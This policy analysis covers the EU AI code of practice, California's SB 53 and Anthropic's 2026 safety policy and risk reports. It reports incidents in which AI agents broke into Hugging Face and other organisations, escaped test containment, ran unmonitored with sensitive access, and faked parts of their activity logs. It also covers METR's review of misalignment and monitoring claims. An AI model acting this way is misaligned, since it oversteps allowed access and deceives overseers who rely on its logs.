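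The code also requires companies to protect model weights from theft. They must plan for a range of attackers, including a group of about ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. A model less capable than one anyone can download is exempt from the security rules.

Independent experts must also evaluate the model unless it is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. After release, the company must give outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators who follow the code's rules can publish their findings, and the company cannot normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. OpenAI's biological jailbreak bounties, by contrast, require secrecy from participants.

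When a model directly or indirectly leads to serious harm, the company must report it to the AI Office by a deadline that depends on the harm.

| Harm | Days to make the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 |
| Death of a person | 10 |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 |

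A reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough to trigger the code's reporting deadline. The reporting rules cover far smaller harms than company frameworks do. OpenAI's framework sets its threshold for severe harm at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, whereas the code could require a report on a single suicide after long conversations with a chatbot.

The company compiles this information in a model report, which it must give the AI Office by the time it releases the model, or up to 15 business days later if it supplies an interim version. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and what would change that judgment. It includes all relevant test results, at least five randomly chosen samples from each test, and a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards. The company must update the report on its most capable models at least every six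 months, unless little has changed or a better model is about to replace them. The code does not require the AI Office to approve a release.

### How the list directs effort

Signatories must assess the four compulsory risks even if they think their model doesn't pose them. A company that considers its new model useless to bioterrorists, for example, still has to test that belief, usually with outside help, and decide what it would do if the model improved. It has to do the same for any other risk only if it first concludes that the risk is systemic.

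Companies can easily exclude many everyday harms at that point, because a systemic risk has to be specific to the most advanced capabilities. A much weaker OpenAI model was already giving some users dangerous answers about suicide in 2020, so a company could argue that this danger does not depend on advanced capabilities. It could argue the same about racist jokes and sexualised images of real people. These harms could still be serious, even though older models can cause them too.

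The drafting history supports this. The first draft, in November 2024, listed six systemic risks: the present four, large-scale discrimination, and the use of models to automate AI research. By the third draft, in March 2025, only those four were compulsory. The final text lists discrimination among the examples companies draw on when looking for further risks. It treats automated AI research as a possible source of risk, and the compulsory assessment of loss of control covers models that create or improve other models on their own.

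European law deals with some everyday harms outside the code of practice. A recent amendment to the AI Act bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or explicit content without the subject's consent, as 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026. A flat ban is simpler than asking companies to estimate a risk and decide how much of it to accept.

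Manipulation is the surprising entry on the compulsory list, since OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion three months before the code appeared. The two differ because the code counts damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights as serious harm, while OpenAI's definition leaves it out. Under the code, speed, irreversibility and the number of people a model reaches all strengthen the case for treating a risk as systemic, though speed and irreversibility are not essential.

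OpenAI signed the whole code, so it has committed to setting measurable tiers for manipulation after all. Outsiders can't easily tell how much testing followed, because a company gives its full framework to the AI Office and may publish only a summary. The code's definition of manipulation also leaves out much of what has hurt ChatGPT's users, such as a chatbot flattering a lonely teenager, because this doesn't involve strategically targeting a large population or a head of government.

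The code improves on OpenAI's criteria by requiring companies to estimate a harm's probability as well as its severity, both of which are needed to estimate expected harm. It also calls for scrutiny in proportion to the risk. But a company may express its estimate as a single word, such as "moderate", which gives it little basis for deciding whether to spend its next €10 million on reducing biological risks or manipulation.

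One of the code's commitments requires a signatory's board or equivalent body to oversee whether the people responsible for systemic risk get appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. At least one senior executive who monitors these risks should have no responsibility for research or products. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets this commitment, covering responsibilities in detail and resources more briefly. The code sets no minimum for those resources and does not require companies to break them down by risk, but the AI Office can now ask for resource figures that no company has published.

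### Who signed, who signed part and who refused

The first 26 signatories included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral, according to Euronews (2025). Anthropic also signed. The European Commission's list of signatories has changed since then, and many on it are small European firms that are probably far below the computing threshold.

Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. TechInformed reported that it accused the rest of the code of "overreach". It still has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Its choice was odd if the safety chapter is the heaviest burden, as the chapter's length suggests. xAI may have minded the copyright rules more, or expected the safety chapter to be little burden.

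Meta refused to sign any part of the code, saying that it restricts innovation and that Europe is on the wrong path. The American government made similar objections and accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. No Chinese company was on the Commission's list of signatories in August 2025 or has appeared on its later lists, so the developers of some of the best open-weight models, including DeepSeek, are missing. They have the same duties under the Act as signatories if they offer a sufficiently large model in Europe, but the AI Office has to work out how they are meeting those duties without a framework that follows the code.

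### What the Commission has done with its powers

Since August 2, 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and restrict access to the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A few days before that article, Stan reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. The code's drafters had backed a call for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit.

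The fine could be smaller than the savings from dropping safeguards. Suppose a hypothetical company has €20 billion in yearly revenue and spends half of it on running its models. If biological classifiers made up 5% of those running costs, in line with Amodei's figure for some of Anthropic's models, dropping them would save €500 million a year. The largest possible fine would be €600 million. A company that expected to go two years before being fined would save €1 billion, so the power to take a model off the European market is probably the better deterrent.

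The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. They went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* lists the subjects as cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies with systemic-risk models got additional questions about their duties.

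Attention soon shifted to two incidents from the summer, in which OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. On September 11 a Commission spokesman told the companies to get their models under control and said the EU could recall the models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

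OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that officials then asked, in the autumn, about every instance in which a model had escaped containment, including whether it had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

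Whether the Act covers these incidents is in dispute. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questioned whether it does, because the models had escaped from test environments and were not products on sale. Lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts testing outside the Commission's authority. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, maintains that existing rules can deal with rogue systems, according to Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems*. The code partly supports her, since signatories accept that they should manage risks during development as well as after release. By signing it, OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore have promised more than the Act alone requires.

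The Commission had not announced a fine, restriction or recall by the end of November. In the same period, the EU postponed its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change the timetable for the most capable models.

So far, enforcement has directed more attention to containment and security than to biology. The Commission has pressed hardest on incidents that made headlines around the world, so news coverage can influence its priorities even though it has a list of catastrophic risks to work from. The Commission's scientific panel has a more even programme, with work planned on all four of the code's compulsory risks.

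### Did the code add anything?

The code can easily be read as a record of what companies already did. Its glossary defines best practice as whatever the companies whose models it covers accept as working best. Virkkunen recommended the code to those companies as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and aligned with their needs, in a statement quoted in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. The code also came too late to have prompted the biological safeguards on Claude Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent, which the companies had built under their own frameworks.

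The drafters call their chapter the best framework of its kind and a possible starting point for global standards. Judging by the text alone, their case is reasonable, because the code is stricter than company practice in several places.

| Subject | Company practice in spring 2025 | The code |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion, and Anthropic's policy left it out | Compulsory, with measurable tiers |
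| Outside evaluation | OpenAI arranged it when it decided a release warranted it | Required, with two exceptions |
| Unprotected models from rivals | OpenAI could relax its safeguards, subject to conditions | No such clause |
| Changes to the framework | The company decided what to explain | Explanation and new text to the AI Office within five business days |
| Test results | The company chose what to publish | Unredacted report to the AI Office |

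Under the code, Anthropic could still relax its security standard just before a launch, as it did with Opus 4, but it would have to explain the change to officials who can fine it. The main fault of a voluntary framework is that a company can weaken a safeguard quietly, and the code makes that harder. The company still writes its own acceptance criteria, though, and could take its rivals' models into account when it does.

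There is much less evidence that the code changed anyone's behavior. The clearest example is Google DeepMind, which added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the code required signatories to cover that risk. Google had signed the code, and earlier versions of the framework had no such threshold. But the company had already been studying manipulation for some time, so the code may have influenced when it added the threshold more than whether it did.

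FAR.AI's July 2026 tests give reason to doubt that the code was driving safeguard work. Google and xAI had both accepted the safety chapter a year earlier, which commits them to safeguards that withstand jailbreaks, yet their models were still easy to jailbreak. If the code had been driving the work, Grok's defences against cyberattacks and radiological weapons should have improved along with its defences against biological weapons, because the code requires companies to address all three risks. But FAR.AI ran its tests before the Commission could punish anyone, and the results would have looked much the same if the companies had been waiting for enforcement before acting.

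Enforcement will change little if officials cannot check what companies tell them. In November, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. In an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they urged the EU to build the capacity to verify test results and computing use, and to follow its questions with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. The AI Office's copies of the model reports would be a good place to start, because they should show which risks each company tested and how well its safeguards worked.

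## California's SB 53 and catastrophic risk in US state law, 2025 to 2026

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. Like the European code, it relies on safety frameworks that companies write themselves. Unlike the code, it is mandatory, and the state can sue a company that breaks its own framework.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had first proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, it would have made leading AI companies determine whether their models could cause mass deaths, undergo yearly outside audits and maintain a kill switch. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and a year later signed SB 53, which left out the audits and the kill switch. A California State Assembly committee analysis called SB 53's approach "very light-touch", and Winshell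 (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened it.

### Who the law covers and what counts as a catastrophe

California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company that has trained one, or started to, is a frontier developer. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the demanding duties apply only to large frontier developers.

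A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in share prices does not count as damage. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- commit a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
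- evade the control of its developer or user

This definition covers biological misuse much better than cyber misuse. A model that helps someone make a pathogen fits the first item even if that person directs every step, but a model that helps someone attack a power grid in the same way does not fit the second, because the attack has human oversight. A company could therefore leave ordinary AI-assisted hacking out of its framework and still comply.

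The single-incident requirement excludes most harms to users. If a chatbot encouraged a thousand suicides over a year, each would be a separate incident with one death.

The law also excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, unless the other source is a foundation model. So a company cannot excuse its model by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same help. OpenAI's 2021 baseline also rules out that argument.

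### What companies have to do

| Duty | Who has it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Large frontier developers | Publish and follow a framework that covers dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessment, security of the weights and risks from internal use. Review it every year. |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | Publish basic facts about each new frontier model by the time of release. Large developers add summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part. |
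| Internal-use summary | Large frontier developers | Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | Tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. |
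| Honest statements | All frontier developers | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also be truthful about whether they follow their frameworks. |

The Governor's Office of Emergency Services receives the summaries and incident reports. It keeps them confidential, and they are exempt from California's public records law.

SB 53 gives special protection to employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If such an employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An employee who works only on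 how a chatbot treats suicidal users would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Only the Attorney General can seek the law's penalties, and only from large frontier developers. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest such company. The EU can fine a company 3% of its turnover. The statute does not explain how to count violations, so a long breach could cost $1 million or many times that. Even at the maximum penalty, a company that saved $500 million a year by dropping its biological classifiers would lose money only if a court found more than 500 violations a year.

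### How the law enforces a company's own promises

SB 53 requires a company to describe its own approach to ten subjects, and a company that departs from its description commits a civil violation. The law does not specify how dangerous a model may be or how well a safeguard must work.

Suppose a company promises not to release a model with dangerous biological abilities until two outside teams have each searched for a universal jailbreak for 200 hours without finding one. If it releases the model after only one team has finished, the Attorney General has a simple case against it, whereas before 2026 the company would have risked only criticism.

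Suppose a second company promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, the wording in OpenAI's 2025 framework, and hires no outside teams. To win a penalty, the Attorney General would have to persuade a court that the safeguards were insufficient, although neither the framework nor the law defines "sufficient". The first company therefore took on more legal risk by making the better promise.

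A company can also change its promise with immediate effect, but it has to publish any material change and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic relaxed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4. Under SB 53, it could have waited until three weeks after the launch to explain the change. OpenAI could also keep its clause about rivals, because relaxing safeguards when a competitor has none is consistent with a framework that allows it. The statute also doesn't require the binding framework to be the same document as a company's voluntary policy. A company could put its cautious promises in the framework and its ambitious ones in the policy, though the rule against misleading statements would still apply to both.

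Supporters of the law think this flexibility is worth having. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that disclosure leaves companies room to experiment, which rigid technical requirements would not. For example, a statute that prescribed the early 2025 design of Anthropic's classifiers would have locked in a system that cost many times as much to run as its replacement. But lawmakers could have required a result, such as resisting expert attack for a stated number of hours, without prescribing a design.

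### The computing threshold

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and that some of them had advanced the frontier. If he measured computing power the way SB 53 does, most of the year's Claude models were not frontier models under California law.

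The statute counts computing power used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications along with that used in the original training run. A hypothetical model that used 8 × 10^25 operations in its original training and 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning would be covered, because the total of 1.1 × 10^26 exceeds the law's threshold of 10^26. If the company then trained a smaller model from scratch on the first model's answers, using 2 × 10^25 operations, the new model might be almost as capable but would probably fall outside the law, because the statute doesn't mention the computing power used to train the model that produced those answers.

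The next table shows what happens to a model below the threshold if the company that made it is still a large frontier developer.

| Provision | Does it reach a model below 10^26 operations? |
|---|---|
| Framework | The company does not have to include the model |
| Transparency report | No |
| Internal-use summary | No |
| Incident report | No, though the law encourages one |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, because this part covers any foundation model |
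| Truthfulness about following the framework | Probably, if the framework includes the model |

A company that has trained even one model above the threshold of 10^26 operations remains a frontier developer. Anthropic would therefore still have to publish a framework if any of its models had passed the threshold. The law, including its whistleblower rules, would not apply to a company whose models all stayed below the threshold, however capable those models were.

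There is also a good argument that a framework can bind a company for models below the statute's computing-power threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI define their own thresholds by what a model can do, regardless of the computing power used to train it. If a company promises safeguards for every model that could help a novice build a weapon, then breaks that promise for a model below the statute's threshold, it has failed to follow its own framework, which the statute penalises. The company could reply that the statute defines both frameworks and catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models, so this promise was never part of its legal duty. The wording slightly favours the company, but no court has decided the point.

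The EU set its threshold at 10^25 operations, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 is presumed to pose systemic risk in Europe but falls outside most of SB 53 in California. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update the law's definitions, although only the legislature can change them. The department has to consider whether companies can tell before training if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check. Companies can predict how much computing power they will use, but outsiders have difficulty verifying it. *Landmark laws for AI transparency* (Shen and Lim) plots leading models against California's threshold using figures from the research group Epoch AI, and Kaplan says public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. Outsiders can test a model's capabilities more easily, but its developer cannot be sure of them before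 training.

### Complaints and incidents in 2026

The duty to publish a framework changed little for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which all had one already. But California did prepare to enforce the law. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) describes the Attorney General's plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

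The first prominent complaint came in February 2026, when a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The framework called for special safeguards on models with high cyber risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The Midas Project said OpenAI had put the model in the high-risk category but released it without those safeguards.

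OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026), published by the anonymous website Intelligibberish, adds that OpenAI considered the safeguards necessary only for models with a kind of autonomy that this one lacked, and acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous. If that account is right, OpenAI's defence depended on its own unclear drafting. No penalty is publicly known. Because of the law, the complaint alleged a violation that could carry a penalty of up to $1 million, where a year earlier it could have alleged only that a company had broken its word.

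The reporting rules had their main test that summer, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Under the statute, a loss of control or the theft of a model's weights is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury.

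SB 53 requires a report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. It exempts only evaluations designed to elicit that behaviour. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was testing hacking ability, and some of its agents faked parts of their own activity logs. The state could reasonably have asked for a report on that basis if the models were above the computing threshold and the deception showed enough added risk.

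Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. At the hearing, committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The public may not learn much more soon, because the state's first summary of incident reports is due in 2027 and will not identify the models, as Johnson (2025) points out.

Later in August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had opposed the law before its models attacked Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Lawmakers had held their hearing on the attack less than two weeks before the request, so OpenAI had an obvious reason to appear cooperative, but stricter reporting rules would also apply to OpenAI.

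### The suit of November 16, 2026

California's suit against OpenAI over the attack relies on general laws that long predate SB 53, not on SB 53 itself. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and a provision on public nuisances. The unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under it.

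The complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how safely it tests its models and of failing to follow its own internal policies. That resembles an SB 53 case, except that SB 53 enforces a company's published framework rather than its internal policies. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, after publicly disclosing 27. An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit singled the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

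The remedies may explain the state's choice. SB 53 provides only a money penalty for breaching a framework, while California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The penalties are smaller under the unfair competition law, at $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000, compared with a maximum of $80 million if each incident had violated SB 53. The total under the unfair competition law could be far higher if the court counted every misled customer.

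The suit is about what happens inside OpenAI while it trains and tests models. In its complaint, the state accepts that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but objects that it leaves them off during experiments. If the state wins, OpenAI will probably have to spend more on containing and monitoring its agents. That spending would do little to stop a customer from getting help with a pathogen from a model.

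### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described that version as going further than SB 53 because it would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks. New York has since enacted the RAISE Act, and Illinois has also enacted a law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a fast-changing technology.

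Congress has so far failed to override these laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI regulation, and an attempt to add a ten-year ban to a defence bill also failed, according to The New Republic. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, as the Stanford Review notes, but an order cannot repeal a statute. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that state bills are converging on published safety frameworks despite this opposition. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and it allows California to accept compliance with an equally strict federal rule on incident reports in place of the state's own rule.

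### More disclosure than safeguards

SB 53 came too late to explain the main biological safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI, which were running by July 2025, two months before Newsom signed the law. According to Brookings, much of the law codifies what major companies already claimed to do. It could still have pushed companies with weaker protection to improve, but six months after it took effect, FAR.AI still found models from Google and xAI cheap to jailbreak. Those results don't show that either company broke the law, which allows a weak safeguard if the company never promised a strong one in its framework.

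A known safeguard failure may not violate SB 53. Anthropic's biological classifiers were off for its contractors until April 2026, more than three months after the law took effect. But the law's definition of deployment excludes giving a model to third parties mainly so they can develop or evaluate it, an exclusion that seems to cover contractors whose ratings help train Claude. To win a penalty, the state would need to show that the models were above the threshold and that Anthropic's binding framework committed the company to protecting the platforms these contractors used.

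SB 53's effect on disclosure is more certain, because large developers now have to publish summaries of their risk assessments and can be penalised for misleading statements. But state officials said the law did not require OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack, one of the year's most important safety disclosures. The law also does not require companies to report how much money, staff or computing power they devote to each danger, so the reports it does require cannot show whether effort has shifted from one danger to another.

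SB 53's effect on safeguards will depend on what companies are willing to promise now that the state can hold them to those promises. A specific commitment to test or protect a model is harder to abandon quietly than it was in 2025, which also gives a company's lawyers more reason to advise against making one.

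## Anthropic rewrites its policy around public goals and risk reports, 2026

Eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced most of the safety framework under which it had introduced its biological classifiers. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, dated February 24, 2026, keeps existing protections but drops the broader promise to pause training or delay a release whenever safeguards fell behind. It adds a public list of safety goals and regular reports on how dangerous Anthropic thinks its models are. The policy is still voluntary. Anthropic handles its legal duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so breaking the policy does not automatically violate SB 53.

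### Why Anthropic stopped promising to act alone

Anthropic justifies the new policy with a collective-action argument that the danger to society depends on what every leading developer does. It reasons that if one company pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful companies will set the pace of development and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

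In its announcement, Anthropic also gave practical reasons. Its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models came out before the results did. Governments had also moved slowly, and RAND considered its own highest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic said that defining its future safeguards to be easy to comply with would have undermined the policy's purpose.

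The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to delay a model to meet the stricter industry recommendations only if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make a good case for their own models' safety. This promise applies only to models that can dramatically accelerate research, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would not trigger it. If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not to delay a model. By contrast, OpenAI's clause about rivals allows weaker safeguards when a competitor has none.

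The collective-action argument is most convincing for protections that one company could not provide alone, such as keeping a foreign intelligence service from stealing its models. It would be a weak reason to drop biological classifiers, which Anthropic can maintain alone, and Anthropic did not use it for that.

### What still binds in biology

| Type of weapon | What Anthropic commits to on its own | What it recommends for every leading developer |
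|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons, with help for people who have basic technical training | Keep its ASL-3 protections or better, including classifiers at least as robust as its first ones | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons, with help for well-resourced teams | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model, and warn policymakers about the most worrying routes to a weapon | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, which would probably require security against theft by states |

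In the middle column, Anthropic commits to keeping certain safeguards running. The last column covers whether they work well enough, and for known weapons Anthropic says only that it expects to meet the standard but cannot guarantee it. The commitment also compares future classifiers with the first ones, from 2025. Anthropic's own automated testing has shown that attackers have improved since then, so a safeguard could satisfy the policy and still give less protection than it did when the company introduced it. Anthropic arguably fell short of even this minimum on the day it adopted the commitment, because the classifiers were still off for its contractors.

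The biological commitment is firmer than before in one respect. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, that a footnote in the old policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection. The new commitment to ASL-3 protections does not depend on competitors. But the old policy also implied that Anthropic would stop if it could not meet its own standard, and Williams and Freund find it unclear whether it still would.

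The new policy leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons, which the old CBRN thresholds included. It also no longer mentions cyber operations, which Anthropic had been assessing but never made a formal category. Anthropic gave no reason, but Williams and Freund suggest that it may have concluded these risks are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. In April, it clarified in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause development whenever it saw fit. In May, version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel weapons. The original version described a model that could significantly help an expert-backed team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Version 3.4, dated July 8, describes a model that could replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit. The damage now need only be comparable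 to COVID-19's, which makes the threshold easier to reach, but replacing a top specialist is harder than giving significant help. Like OpenAI's threshold, the new one has a fixed baseline, here a world with only the AI models of 2023.

### The Roadmap as a way to budget

The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals in security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls it a "forcing function" for work that would otherwise be "challenging to appropriately prioritize and resource". Such work needs help from several teams and can conflict with commercial priorities, so managers can easily assign too few engineers to it.

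Unlike a threshold in the old policy, a Roadmap goal can't delay a launch, but the people responsible for a project can cite the public goal when they ask for staff or computing power. Anthropic says the goals are not hard commitments, but it promises to grade itself openly, keep old versions online and try not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot meet it. The main penalty for missing a goal is embarrassment, which is weak here because a missed target for testing biological classifiers is unlikely to make the news. Embarrassment may work better inside the company, where every full-time employee can see the Roadmap.

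Anthropic has reported meeting two goals. On April 2, it marked as complete an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. How long a company keeps conversations affects whether investigators can notice misuse spread over weeks. But the goal was only to write the report, so meeting it doesn't show that Anthropic changed how long it keeps data. In the same update, Anthropic marked a security goal as achieved because it had launched some ambitious research projects, and replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects. Anthropic met both goals within 37 days of publishing the policy, so it had probably planned and staffed much of the work already.

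The second safeguards goal was for internal testing to outperform the bug bounty, and Anthropic met it in October with Anvil. This is better evidence that the Roadmap changed where Anthropic put its effort, because Anthropic had to build something new and had set a measurable goal more than seven months earlier. But Anvil also has a commercial use, so Anthropic might have built it without the Roadmap.

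The Roadmap describes results but not what Anthropic will spend on them, an obvious gap for anyone trying to follow safeguard effort. Williams and Freund suggest that the company could commit to a minimum level of staffing or investment for its goals, which would be easy to promise and check. If the Roadmap helps any team get more engineers, it will be one working on catastrophic risk, not everyday harms. Anthropic leaves everyday harms to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society, neither of which has a public list of graded goals.

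### What the Risk Reports revealed

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months on its public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. For each danger, the company estimates the risk that remains after its safeguards and says whether a model has crossed a threshold. It must also explain why the benefits justify the overall risk. If its case depends heavily on rivals' models being dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

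Anthropic must also report significant departures from the safeguards it described before. It did so in the August report, disclosing the eleven months without classifiers for contractors. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating for automated AI research at "low", but with less confidence, because its models had become too capable for the best tests. The Next Web noted that the report covered an internal model Anthropic had no plans to release. A post by thezvi lists other disclosures, including AI agents that had run without monitoring or restrictions and had access to sensitive resources.

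These admissions make Anthropic look worse, so they are more credible than its claims of success. They also show the limits of self-reporting, since the February report could not disclose a gap Anthropic had not yet found.

### METR checks the reports

Anthropic must obtain an external review only if a report covers a model that can dramatically accelerate AI research and the report omits information that an outside expert would need. Anthropic decides whether a model is that capable. Since version 3.2, the Trust can also request a review and must approve the reviewer. Anthropic has voluntarily sought some reviews, mainly from the non-profit METR.

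In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's claims about automated research. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was low, though METR agreed with the conclusion based on other evidence. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to reflect changes the two had discussed.

In its August report, Anthropic argued that its models probably lacked strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely given how it had trained and tested them, and that monitoring and other controls would probably prevent a catastrophe if some misalignment had escaped notice. METR gave its assessment on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Its best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models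 were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The two judgements are consistent, because a model can be too weak to do much damage even if nobody knows what it would try to do. But this is less reassuring as models become more capable, and the report warned that the relevant abilities might change suddenly.

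METR's reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and described their assessment as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the assessment's publication or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing, even though the assessment was not all praise. METR says it did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's review.

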